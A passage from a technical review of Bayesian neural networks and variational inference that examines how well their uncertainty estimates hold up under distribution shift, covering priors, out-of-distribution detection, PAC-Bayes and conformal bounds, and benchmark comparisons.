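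They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, again with distributions only in the first and last layers. With one draw, peak sharpness was lower than in ordinary training at every learning rate, though by less than the factor of two that γ = 1 would imply. Raising M from 1 to 16 on CIFAR-10 increased sharpness and reduced accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, so the setting that needed the least computation, M = 1, also performed best. Compared with ordinary training, IBVI was about as accurate on clean images and consistently more accurate on corrupted ones, with a better negative log-likelihood.

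The comparison does not include ensembles or any other Bayesian method. Both this paper and the one by Wenger and colleagues define the negative log-likelihood using the probability of the predicted class instead of the correct one. That measure would reward overconfidence, so the calibration and accuracy results are safer evidence, unless the definition is a mistake in the write-up. Flat minima may explain the gain in accuracy, but Marusic and colleagues leave open how sampling noise affects the quality of the learned distribution, and therefore the quality of its uncertainty.

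### The prior in the starting point

A Bayesian can reply that IBVI still has a prior, which is the distribution q starts from. Where the data don't determine the weights, q keeps its starting distribution, just as an exact posterior keeps its prior. Marusic and colleagues restate a theorem that makes this dependence precise. If the true function is drawn from the starting distribution of a linear model and the labels contain no noise, the expected squared error of the mean prediction equals the variance under q at every test input and every stage of training. The theorem doesn't guarantee accurate uncertainty if the starting distribution is wrong.

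IBVI can therefore have the same fault that Izmailov and colleagues found in fixed priors. A smaller initial variance would prevent this, as would a narrower prior. The hidden prior is also harder to state than an ordinary one. Changing a weight's units leaves the KL divergence unchanged, but it changes the Wasserstein distance and the path of gradient descent. This is why Wenger and colleagues devote much of their paper to how the initial values and learning rates should scale with the width of the network.

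Without a penalty, q may also collapse to a point. In the two-weight model, the correlations in S prevent this. If the weights are independent under q, the expected loss includes σ₁² + σ₂², which is minimised only when both variances are zero, so the unpenalised optimum has no uncertainty at (3, −3) or anywhere else. The theorems assume a covariance of the form SSᵀ in which only the rank of S is restricted, and Wenger and colleagues say that the effect of other forms remains an open problem.

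Marusic and colleagues tracked the variance in a network with 100 hidden units, trained on three points, in which only the output layer was random. Variance at the training inputs fell by several orders of magnitude, while the total variance of the weights stayed close to its starting value. So q did not collapse, but three points can constrain at most three of the 100 directions in the output layer.

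The variance is less protected in the image experiments. On CIFAR-10, the random layers of ResNet-34 contain about 7,000 weights, and the training set has 45,000 images. The last layer receives 512 features. If the training images vary in all 512 directions, no direction is free, and long training should drive the variance towards zero in all of them. Any remaining variance would mean that training stopped early or that the features varied in fewer directions. Neither paper reports how much variance those layers retained, so it is uncertain whether the theory explains the good results on corrupted images.

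### Other penalties

Between the ELBO and no penalty at all lies generalised variational inference, which replaces the KL with another measure of distance D:

E_q[loss] + λ D(q, p)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Wasserstein objective for functions from the previous section is one example. Possibilistic variants from 2025 go further and replace probabilities, which must sum to 1, with degrees of possibility, the largest of which must equal 1. Wenzel and colleagues point to another alternative, which Andrés Masegosa proposed in 2019 and which rewards disagreement among the networks drawn from q. In theory, training this way can give better predictions than the Bayes posterior when the model is wrong.

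Wenger and colleagues tested one such replacement by training their image classifiers with an explicit Wasserstein penalty at several strengths. On both clean and corrupted images, these classifiers had test error similar to or higher than IBVI's. Their uncertainty estimates were roughly as good as IBVI's, and were better only at penalty strengths that reduced accuracy.

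## Can a posterior learned on one distribution describe uncertainty on another?

Changing the optimiser, the variational family or the KL weight changes the distribution a network learns. Whether these changes help under shift depends on whether the exact posterior is worth approximating there. Bayes' rule gives a reason to think it is, but only if the prior and likelihood are correct.

### What Bayes' rule promises

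Suppose that a network's weights are drawn from the prior and that this network generates every label. The posterior's prediction is then the true probability of a label given everything observed so far. Over many such problems, 80% of the predictions made with probability 0.8 will be right. This holds even when the test inputs do not resemble the training inputs, provided that the same network labels both, as it does under covariate shift, and that the choice of test inputs does not depend on its hidden weights. A correct Bayesian model is therefore calibrated under covariate shift when averaged over the problems that the prior describes, though it may be overconfident on any one of them.

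A wrong prior affects uncertainty estimates more at some inputs than at others. In the earlier two-weight model, the training data determine only the sum of the weights. Suppose the true weights have a standard deviation of 2 instead of the assumed 1. At the familiar input (1, 1), the exact posterior's 90% interval contains the true output 89.5% of the time, because the data have corrected the prior. At the shifted input (3, −3), the interval contains it only 59% of the time. A test on held-out familiar data would not reveal this drop in coverage.

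More data cannot correct a model that excludes the true function. Suppose the inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, the true output is x², the labels have noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the model allows only straight lines. The best line is x − 1/6. With 10,000 examples and a wide prior, the model predicts 2.83 at x = 3 with a posterior standard deviation of about 0.009, but the right answer is 9. The lines drawn from the posterior are nearly identical because the data determine the best line precisely, and their spread does not include the possibility that the true function is not a line.

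### A posterior with no model of the inputs

A classifier models p(y | x, w), the probability of a label given an input. Adding a model of the inputs, p(x), that does not involve w leaves the posterior over weights unchanged, because p(x) cancels out of Bayes' rule. The posterior therefore contains no estimate of how common an input is. Samples from it give different predictions for an unusual input only if the prior includes functions that fit the training data but differ at that input.

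*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) describes a model that contains only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Once the data show that g is right, no uncertainty about the function remains, even at inputs unlike any in the training set. A neural network can represent far more functions, but D'Angelo and Henning argue that this alone does not make it good at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

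They test the argument with Gaussian process regression, where inference is exact, so approximation error cannot explain the results. A Gaussian process has a kernel k(x, x′), the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The posterior variance at a test input x* is

Var[f(x*)] = k(x*, x*) − Σᵢ βᵢ k(x*, xᵢ)

The first term is the prior variance. The sum is the reduction due to the training inputs xᵢ, and its coefficients βᵢ depend on those inputs and x*.

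With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²), the prior variance is 1 everywhere, and a training point reduces the variance only within a distance set by l. The posterior variance is then roughly a constant minus an estimate of the density of the training inputs, which makes it suitable for OOD detection. With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, the prior variance grows with distance from the origin, and a training point can reduce the variance far away because the covariances depend on the angle between two inputs as well as on their lengths.

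The table shows the difference for two training points, at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), with a noise variance of 0.02. The RBF kernel has l = 1, and the ReLU network has one hidden layer with weight and bias variances of 1.

| Test input | Distance to nearest training point | Posterior SD, RBF | Posterior SD, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| (0, 0) | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| (4, 4) | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
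| (2, −2) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

Both kernels separate the training point from the other three inputs. But for two inputs equally far from the data, the ReLU kernel gives less uncertainty to the one between the training points.

With more data, the difference can become a failure to detect out-of-distribution inputs. D'Angelo and Henning drew 50 training points from two concentric rings. The RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in the centre and in the gap between the rings, but ReLU networks did not. Networks of modest width, sampled with HMC, behaved like infinitely wide ones, as Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) had also found in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* Replacing ReLU with a cosine activation gave a kernel close to the RBF one and restored the high uncertainty in both regions. So for small problems, one can choose an architecture whose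 prior makes the posterior a good detector.

This remedy did not carry over to images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart, then tested whether uncertainty identified the other eight digits and pictures of clothing. The average AUROC was 0.892 on the digits and 0.979 on the clothing with an RBF kernel (l = 5), compared with 0.884 and 0.995 with the ReLU kernel. The RBF kernel measures distance pixel by pixel, and by that measure some unfamiliar images are closer to the training images than some ordinary test images are. A small l therefore flags some familiar images as unfamiliar, while a large l misses some unfamiliar ones.

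These results are evidence against using OOD detection to test approximate inference. If nobody knows how well the exact posterior detects a given kind of unfamiliar image, a high AUROC may mean only that the approximation differs from that posterior in a helpful way. This applies to the detection results for IVON and VIKING.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can also conflict with predicting well. In another experiment, D'Angelo and Henning fitted a sine wave with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had a mean squared error of 0.014 on withheld test data, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. But the periodic kernel's uncertainty stayed low far outside the training range, so it was useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs. If the function really is periodic, that confidence is justified. The periodic prior therefore suits a user who wants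 calibrated predictions, but not one who wants a warning about every new input.

### Confidence far from the data

ReLU networks have a more specific problem, which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) analyse in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If we multiply an input by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logits and the gaps between them change linearly with α. Hein and colleagues prove that for almost every input the confidence tends to 1 as α grows, provided no two classes have identical linear functions in the outer regions. Temperature scaling only delays this, since dividing the logits by 2 means the same confidence occurs at twice the distance.

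In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) ask what a Gaussian distribution over the weights changes. They study two-class networks and use the approximation from the earlier logistic example, which in general form is sigmoid(z), with

z = m/√(1 + πv/8)

where m is the mean logit and v its variance. Far from the data, m grows in proportion to α and v in proportion to α², so the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate. Confidence settles at a level below 1. The result does not require the Gaussian to be a good approximation to the posterior, and a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough.

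The limit need not be close to one half. For the last-layer version, it is at most

sigmoid(‖μ‖/√(πλ/8))

where μ is the mean of the weights and λ is their smallest variance in any direction. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and λ = 1, the bound is 0.83. With λ = 0.0001, it exceeds 0.9999. A posterior that is very sure about even one combination of weights therefore gets almost no protection from the theorem.

A later paper by the same three researchers, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, removes the remaining confidence. It adds a Gaussian process built from infinitely many ReLU units. The variance of this process is negligible near the data and grows as α³, so the logit's standard deviation grows faster than its mean. In the table's example, the mean is m = 0.3α, the Gaussian weights give a variance of 0.04α², and the extra process adds 0.001α³.

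| α | Fixed weights | Gaussian weights | Gaussian weights with extra process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

The extra process can be added to a trained network because it is not fitted to the data. Like the RBF kernel, it encodes the modeller's decision that predictions should become more uncertain with distance from the training data.

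Kristiadi and colleagues faced a similar decision in the first paper when choosing the prior width. They prove that a wider prior lowers confidence on both familiar and distant inputs. Likelihood on held-out data cannot determine how wide the prior should be, because those data are all close to the training set. They therefore chose a width that also gave low confidence on images of random noise. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a last-layer Gaussian then reduced average confidence from 98.9% to 50.6% on noise scaled up 100 times, and from 96.3% to 76.4% on ordinary test images.

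The theorem does not apply to more than two classes, and the results there varied. On noise scaled up 2,000 times, the last-layer Gaussian left a ten-class MNIST network's confidence at 99.9%, while a richer Gaussian over all the layers reduced it to 55.6%.

Sensor readings and laboratory measurements can be this distant if they have no natural limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images. A blurred photograph or a house number is unfamiliar but not distant in this sense. The last-layer Gaussian raised a CIFAR-10 network's AUROC on house numbers only from 0.958 to 0.964. The theorem also does not cover inputs between clusters of training data, where Foong and colleagues found mean-field networks overconfident.

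### A guarantee that does not need the right prior

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit the error of a randomly drawn network without assuming that the prior is correct. For a loss between 0 and 1, a standard version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training examples, every distribution q satisfies

R(q) ≤ R̂(q) + √( [KL(q ‖ p) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N) )

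Here R̂(q) is the average training loss of networks drawn from q, and R(q) is their expected loss on new data. The prior p must be fixed before anyone sees the training data. A poor prior makes the KL term large and the bound loose, but the bound still holds.

If the KL is 5,000 nats, N is 50,000 and δ is 0.05, the logarithm is about 9.1 and the gap is √(5,009.1/100,000), or about 0.22. If networks drawn from q misclassify 5% of the training images, we can then be 95% confident that they misclassify no more than 27% of new ones. The million weights in the earlier example, each with a penalty of 1.93 nats, would give a gap of 4.4, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

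D'Angelo and Henning give another version, due to Olivier Catoni, with a constant β chosen in advance:

R(q) ≤ [1 − exp(−βR̂(q) − (KL(q ‖ p) + ln(1/δ))/N)] / (1 − e^(−β))

With β = 2, the same example gives a limit of 21% instead of 27%. Minimising this bound is the same as minimising NβR̂(q) + KL(q ‖ p), which has the form of the negative ELBO with a KL weight of 1/β. The KL penalty therefore has a justification that does not depend on Bayes' rule, although the bound requires a bounded loss and the log-likelihood is unbounded.

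Both bounds assume that the training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution, so a small KL no longer guarantees anything about the loss if the test distribution changes. The bounds also limit only the average loss, which may be low even if confidence is wrong on a rare group of inputs.

A bound for shifted inputs needs a further quantity. Under covariate shift, the expected test loss is the training-distribution loss weighted by the density ratio

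r(x) = p_test(x)/p_train(x)

If r never exceeds 10, the expected loss is at most ten times as large, so a limit of 5% becomes 50%. If some test inputs could never have occurred in training, r is infinite for those inputs and the bound gives no information. The MNIST images with bright corner pixels, on which HMC failed, are inputs of this kind.

Another approach compares pairs of networks drawn independently from q. In a two-class problem, exactly one of the two is wrong whenever they disagree, so

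R(q) = ½ P(they disagree) + P(both are wrong)

Measuring the first term on shifted inputs requires only predictions, but measuring the second also requires labels. If the draws disagree on 10% of the shifted inputs and are both wrong on 2%, the error rate is 7%. If they are both wrong on 30%, the error rate is 35%, even though they still disagree on only 10%. In the earlier example with 1,000 ReLU units, almost every draw made the same mistake, so nearly all the error was in the second term. An unlabelled test set can therefore show that the draws disagree more than they did in training, but low disagreement does not establish that they are right.

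### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction adds an error margin to any trained model's predictions and needs no prior. The simplest version computes the model's absolute errors on 99 held-out examples and uses the 90th smallest as the margin on either side of each new prediction. If the new example is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors. The interval then contains the true value at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is.

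Badkul and Xie (2025) compared this approach with MC dropout in *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*. They predicted how strongly drug-like molecules bind to proteins, and split the data by the molecules' core structure, or scaffold, to create a shift. The intervals were supposed to contain 90% of the true values. MC dropout's intervals contained 16% and those from ordinary conformal prediction contained 91%, but the conformal intervals were almost 11 times as wide on average.

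The dropout estimates were still informative. MC dropout scored 0.59 on a measure of how well uncertainty ranks errors (lower is better). Ordinary conformal prediction, which gives nearly every molecule an interval of the same width, scored 0.80. Badkul and Xie's method estimates uncertainty from several expert networks within one model and uses conformal prediction to set the scale. The version that ranked errors better scored 0.58, and its intervals contained 91% of the true values. So a Bayesian approximation may rank its errors reasonably well even when its intervals are far too narrow, and held-out errors can be used to correct the width.

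The 91% is encouraging, but exchangeability fails when the test distribution differs from that of the held-out data, and Badkul and Xie acknowledge that the guarantee can then degrade. They name weighted conformal prediction as a natural next step. It weights each held-out error by the density ratio r at its input, and weights the new example the same way. The margin is the smallest error at which the accumulated weights reach 90% of the total. Suppose the 99 held-out examples each have weight 1 and the new input has weight 20, because it is 20 times as common in the test distribution as in the held-out one. The held-out errors then carry only 99/119, or 83%, of the total weight, so they never reach 90% and the interval is infinite.

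That answer is useless for making a decision, but it accurately reflects how little we can learn from the old data. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior would give a finite interval at the same input, but the width of that interval may come almost entirely from the prior.

A common way to estimate the density ratio in practice is to train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from unlabelled test inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input a 0.8 probability of coming from the test set, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This method makes the assumption partly checkable, unlike the prior in directions along which the training inputs never vary. But the method requires a sample of the new inputs before deployment, and it works only where the two distributions overlap. A classifier can separate photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, so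 the estimated ratios would be very large for one set and close to zero for the other.

### When the relation between inputs and labels changes

Weighted conformal prediction and the covariate-shift version of Bayes' guarantee both assume that p(y | x) stays the same. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example adopts a stricter definition of the disease that reverses the labels of 8% of the scans. The scans do not change, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere. If the classifier was right about 95% of the scans under the old definition, including all those whose labels changed, its accuracy falls to 87% while its confidence stays the same.

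A modeller can allow for such changes in advance, for example by letting the weights drift over time, which widens the predictions. The old records may show how often definitions changed in the past, but new labels are needed to detect that this one has just changed, and they can do so quickly. If the classifier's stated error rate is 5%, it should make about 5 mistakes in 100 newly labelled scans. After the change in definition, the expected number is 13, and a classifier whose error rate was still 5% would make that many or more only about 0.15% of the time.

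## Do variational methods beat cheaper ones on shifted test data?

Unlike a hospital without new labels, benchmark designers can check a model's uncertainty under shift, because they know the correct answers for the shifted inputs. Ovadia and colleagues ran what they believed was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They tested an ordinary network and six alternatives: temperature scaling, MC dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, a mean-field variational network, and two versions that use less compute by applying dropout or the variational distribution only to the last layer. Except on ImageNet, an automated search chose each method's settings by log-likelihood on held-out data without shift. No method could therefore be tuned to the shift in advance, and most users can't do this either.

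### Digits, photographs and advertisements

Ovadia and colleagues rotated MNIST digits or moved them sideways by increasing amounts. All the methods lost accuracy at a similar rate. The variational network was the least accurate on unaltered digits, but under strong shifts it had the best Brier score by a wide margin. Its predictions were the least confident overall, and its high-confidence predictions were right more often than those of the other methods. On images of letters, which belong to none of the ten classes, its predictions had higher entropy than those of most other methods.

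Lower confidence on all inputs could explain much of this. Suppose two networks are each right about 40% of the time on heavily rotated digits, one always with confidence 0.9 and the other always with 0.5, and both spread the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes. Their Brier scores are 1.08 and 0.81 (lower is better), so the less confident network does better. If both are right 98% of the time on ordinary digits, the scores are 0.05 and 0.30, and the more confident network does better. Lowering confidence on all inputs also raises accuracy among high-confidence predictions, since only the most confident ones still pass the threshold. The MNIST results therefore do not establish that the variational network was less confident on the digits it got wrong than on those it got right.

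Temperature scaling can also make a network less confident, but the temperature that worked for unrotated digits did not work for rotated ones. Under shift, nearly every method except the ordinary network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling.

The ranking changed on photographs. Ovadia and colleagues applied the 80 corruptions described earlier to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With mild corruption, the methods had similarly low ECE. As the corruption grew stronger, accuracy fell and ECE rose for every method, but the ensemble stayed the most accurate and the best calibrated. Temperature scaling's ECE started low but rose sharply. MC dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling. The two last-layer methods did worse than the ordinary network on corrupted images and on house numbers.

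An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might have come from size alone. To check this, the researchers doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks. The larger networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong corruption, so size is an unlikely explanation. However, doubling the filters is a much smaller change than training ten networks, and the researchers did not try it on a variational network.

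The variational network for CIFAR-10 also differed from the others in design. Ovadia and colleagues found a fully variational residual network hard to train, so they made only one layer in each residual branch variational. They also removed batch normalisation, changed the activation function, carefully tuned the initial values and set the prior's widths from the data (empirical Bayes). The CIFAR-10 result is therefore not a test of a fixed prior, and the architecture changes may have helped or harmed calibration regardless of the variational objective.

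The researchers say variational inference is difficult to get working on ImageNet and on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network for text. They also tried to predict ad clicks from 37 million records, and created a shift by replacing categorical features with random values. The variational network did so poorly that they left it out of the results, and its last-layer version generally did no better than the ordinary network. Ensembles were best at most levels of shift, though dropout had a better Brier score once more than 60% of the values were random. Temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than no correction.

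In the text experiment, the models were trained on posts from ten internet newsgroups and tested on posts from ten others. Only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about the new groups. Ensembles were also best on a genomics problem, although all the methods left much room for improvement.

Ovadia and colleagues conclude that how methods rank on MNIST does not reflect how they rank on other data sets. This also weakens some of the later evidence for variational methods, including VIKING's largest gains over IVON, which came from small networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

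### Shifts that arise in use

Synthetic corruptions are easy to control but may not resemble the data a network receives in use. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) proposed a test based on a medical task instead. A network checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, and refers its most uncertain cases to an expert. If the network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 scans, referring 200 at random would leave accuracy on the other 800 at about 90%, the same as before. If the 200 most uncertain scans include 60 of the errors, referring them raises accuracy on the rest to 95%.

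The paper was a reaction to the UCI data sets, small regression problems that many researchers used to test Bayesian networks. It warns that relying on them could badly distort the field by favouring methods that do not suit large applications. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) extended the idea to a set of tasks designed to test the predictions and uncertainty estimates of Bayesian and other methods.

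In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison on such problems. They used six data sets from WILDS, a collection in which the shift between training and test data arises in a real application. The table describes the three image classification tasks, for which they fine-tuned pretrained convolutional networks.

| Task | Shifted test images | Bayes by Backprop compared with other single networks |
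|---|---|---|
| Identify 182 animal species | New camera locations | About as accurate as MAP; better calibrated than MC dropout and SWAG |
| Classify 62 kinds of building and land use from satellites | Different years | About as accurate as MAP; better calibrated than MC dropout and SWAG |
| Identify 1,139 genetic treatments from images of cells | New batches of experiments | Much less accurate than the non-variational methods |

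To tell overconfidence from underconfidence, Seligmann and colleagues used a signed version of ECE. It subtracts average confidence from accuracy in each bin and sums the weighted differences without taking absolute values. In the earlier example, 60 predictions had confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and 40 had confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.65. The signed error is 0.6 × (−0.10) + 0.4 × 0.05 = −0.04, and the negative sign indicates overconfidence.

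This measure always equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, here 0.74 − 0.78, regardless of the bins. A network that is overconfident on half its inputs and equally underconfident on the other half would therefore get a perfect score. For this reason, Seligmann and colleagues also report the ordinary ECE. They found that the two were usually nearly equal in size, because most networks were either overconfident or underconfident on almost all their predictions.

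They also trained ensembles of Bayesian networks. A deep ensemble represents several separate regions of good weights, or modes, by one point each, whereas a single variational distribution covers the area around one mode. An ensemble of variational networks covers the area around several modes. According to Seligmann and colleagues, an ensemble of MC dropout networks had already been more accurate than a deep ensemble in the 2019 retinopathy benchmark.

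On the three image classification tasks, ensembles of every kind were much more accurate than single networks and generally much better calibrated, even though all the members started from the same pretrained weights and initially differed only in their last layers. Making the members Bayesian, for example with SWAG or MC dropout, improved accuracy and calibration only slightly more.

Ensembles improve calibration mostly by lowering confidence, which can make them underconfident. Suppose averaging raises accuracy by 2 percentage points and lowers confidence by 8. If the single networks were overconfident by 10 points, the ensemble is calibrated on average, but if they were already calibrated on average, it is underconfident by 10 points. Seligmann and colleagues observed this underconfidence when the single networks were already fairly well calibrated.

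IVON was better calibrated than Bayes by Backprop on the animal photographs, but on the satellite images it barely improved on the MAP network. On the cell images, all the variational methods that learn a distribution for each weight were much less accurate than the rest. The remaining variational method, Stein variational gradient descent, trains several ordinary networks that repel one another in weight space. It performed much like MAP on these tasks.

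Variational training gave the best calibration on a regression task, estimating the wealth of African communities from satellite images. The networks were trained from scratch, and all had similar accuracy. Rank-1 variational inference, which uses a low-rank distribution over the weights with several components, was the best calibrated. Bayes by Backprop was among the best-calibrated single networks, but an ensemble of Bayes by Backprop networks was the worst calibrated of the ensembles. IVON did so much worse than the other methods that Seligmann and colleagues left it out of the plot. Variational training had its clearest advantage in accuracy on the remaining two tasks, which used a fine-tuned language model to classify text. Last-layer Bayes by Backprop and Rank-1 variational inference were the most accurate methods there by a large margin, though they were no better calibrated than MAP.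 Ensembles brought no benefit on these two tasks.

A separate experiment tested how closely each method's predictions matched those of HMC on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It used total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. If HMC gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a network gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total variation is 0.2. Single SWAG, MC dropout and IVON networks were closer to HMC than a deep ensemble, and an ensemble of IVON networks was the closest.

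IVON's success here and its uneven results on WILDS suggest that approximating the posterior well does not guarantee good predictions under shift, as do HMC's failures on corrupted images. Separate HMC runs disagreed with one another, so critics doubt that these HMC samples represent the true posterior, a weakness in the comparison that Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge.

### Galaxies from another telescope

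Mohan and Scaife could use HMC more directly because their problem was small. They trained a LeNet-like network on 584 images of radio galaxies to distinguish those with bright edges from those with dark edges. The table gives their results on 104 familiar test images. The HMC and Bayes by Backprop figures come from their 2024 benchmark.

| Method | Test error | Uncertainty calibration error | Training time |
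|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 4.16% ± 0.45 | 14.76 ± 0.95 | 7 days |
| Bayes by Backprop | 3.94% ± 0.01 | 12.77 ± 6.11 | 40 minutes |
| IVON, effective sample size 10N | 3.07% ± 1.47 | 8.37 ± 4.12 | 25 minutes |
| IVON, effective sample size 100N | 3.36% ± 1.23 | 12.19 ± 6.57 | 25 minutes |

The calibration measure compares the error rate in each bin with the entropy of the predictions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it differs from ECE. The differences in test error are tiny, since 3.07% of 104 images is about three mistakes and 3.94% is about four. IVON's advantage in calibration is larger, but the variation between runs is also large.

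The effective sample size is IVON's λ. Setting it to 100N makes the 584 images count as 58,400, which lowers the posterior temperature to 0.01 and divides every σ by ten if the curvature h stays the same. With Mohan and Scaife's weight decay of δ = 0.0001, the optimal σ for a weight with no effect on the training loss is 4.1 at N, 1.3 at 10N and 0.41 at 100N. They tried 0.1N, N, 10N and 100N, and 10N worked best. At 100N, calibration went back to about the level of Bayes by Backprop.

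The detection test used images of ordinary optical galaxies and 117 images of the same two kinds of radio galaxy from a telescope with different resolution and sensitivity. IVON clearly separated the optical galaxies from the familiar images. On the radio galaxies from the other telescope, HMC was the most reliable, followed by Bayes by Backprop and then IVON. HMC can therefore detect some natural shifts well, even though it failed on corrupted images.

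This ranking comes from comparing histograms by eye, with no AUROC or other detection score. Mohan and Scaife also do not say which effective sample size the plotted IVON network used. The histograms show an energy score, which is low when a draw from q gives at least one class a large logit:

E = −ln Σ exp(logit), averaged over the draws

This score does not measure whether the draws agree. If every draw gives the two classes logits of 5 and 0, the energy is −5.01. If half the draws give 0 and 5 instead, the energy is still −5.01, although the average prediction falls from near certainty to 50% for each class. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about epistemic uncertainty, which is the main reason for averaging over weights. Experts had labeled the 117 galaxies, so Mohan and Scaife could also have measured accuracy and calibration on them, but they report only the energy scores.

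### Are variational networks overconfident on unfamiliar scans?

*Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) states that variational networks often become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. It cites Ovadia and colleagues (2019), whose results only partly support this. In their comparison, last-layer variational networks did worse than an ordinary network on several unfamiliar data sets, but the fully variational MNIST network made predictions with unusually low confidence.

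The medical experiments do not test the claim directly. Xu and colleagues trained a variational network on 39,580 chest X-rays to recognise pneumonia, COVID-19 and scans with no finding, then added a training loss that penalises confident mistakes and uncertain correct answers. For the detection test they used 8,500 scans showing five other conditions, such as a collapsed lung. With the added loss, the network's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.711, which rose to 0.745 after a form of temperature scaling with separate temperatures for confident and uncertain predictions. Methods based on the distance to training images scored between 0.590 and 0.650. The comparison does not include the predictive uncertainty of the plain variational network, so it cannot show whether that network was overconfident.

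Results on scans like those used in training show the opposite. Xu and colleagues report the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. For the plain variational network, this share was 43% and accuracy was 95%. The other 57% of predictions were either right but uncertain or wrong but certain. Since only 5% of all predictions were wrong, at least 52% were right but uncertain. By this measure, the network was mainly too cautious on these scans. MC dropout had a better share, 63%, but a lower accuracy, 93%. The added loss raised the variational network's share to 90% and its accuracy to 97%.

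In a second experiment, with retinal photographs, Xu and colleagues cut the training set to a quarter of its size. The plain network became more uncertain, as a Bayesian network should, and its average entropy on correct predictions rose from 0.34 to 0.56. With the added loss, the average rose only from 0.19 to 0.26. The researchers count this stability as an advantage, and the network trained with the added loss did stay more accurate. But less data should leave more epistemic uncertainty, so a smaller rise in entropy is not necessarily better.

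The chest X-ray test also has a design weakness, because the scans with no finding and the unfamiliar scans came from one archive, while the pneumonia and COVID-19 scans came from others. A network that had partly learned to recognise the archive would confidently label the unfamiliar scans as having no finding. This could lower every method's detection score for reasons unrelated to the prior or the variational family. All the experiments used a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

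On familiar scans, ordinary temperature scaling reduced the calibration error (ECE) of the network with the added loss from 0.56% to 0.39%, while the two-temperature method raised it to 1.00%. Xu and colleagues designed their method to bring entropy and confidence into a chosen relation, not to match confidence to accuracy.

### Variational prediction without sampling

One practical argument against variational networks is that they need many forward passes for each prediction. The single-pass method of Wieczorek and colleagues, Calibrated Variance Propagation, removes most of this cost. It treats each signal in the network as a Gaussian and calculates how each layer changes its mean and variance. For example, suppose a signal with mean 2 and variance 0.04 passes through a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. If the two are independent, the output has mean 1 and variance

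(0.01 + 0.25) × 0.04 + 0.01 × 2² = 0.050

Activation functions need more care. If a signal with mean 0 and variance 1 enters a ReLU unit, the average output is 0.40, because the unit sets negative values to zero. An earlier method, Streamlining, replaces the function with a straight line around the mean, so the average signals match those in a network without weight uncertainty. Wieczorek and colleagues instead use the exact mean and variance, and apply a similar correction to normalisation layers.

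The method ignores correlations between signals, and the resulting errors accumulate over many layers. To correct them, Wieczorek and colleagues multiply the variance at selected layers by factors fitted on held-out data. The table gives results for two tasks that combine images and text: judging whether a sentence describes a pair of photographs, and answering questions about a photograph. Coverage is again the share of inputs the network can answer at a fixed error rate, here 0.5%.

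| Method | Sentences: coverage | Sentences: ECE | Questions: coverage | Questions: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights only | 8.5% | 5.9% | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Mean weights, temperature scaling | 8.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| Four draws from q | 14.0% | 3.9% | 10.5% | 2.1% |
| Single pass | 14.6% | 1.3% | 10.8% | 3.7% |

The single pass takes two to three times as long as one draw. Its coverage matches or slightly exceeds that of four draws, although the difference on the sentence task is well within the variation between runs. Temperature scaling calibrates the sentence network equally well but does not improve coverage, because a single temperature barely changes which predictions have the highest confidence.

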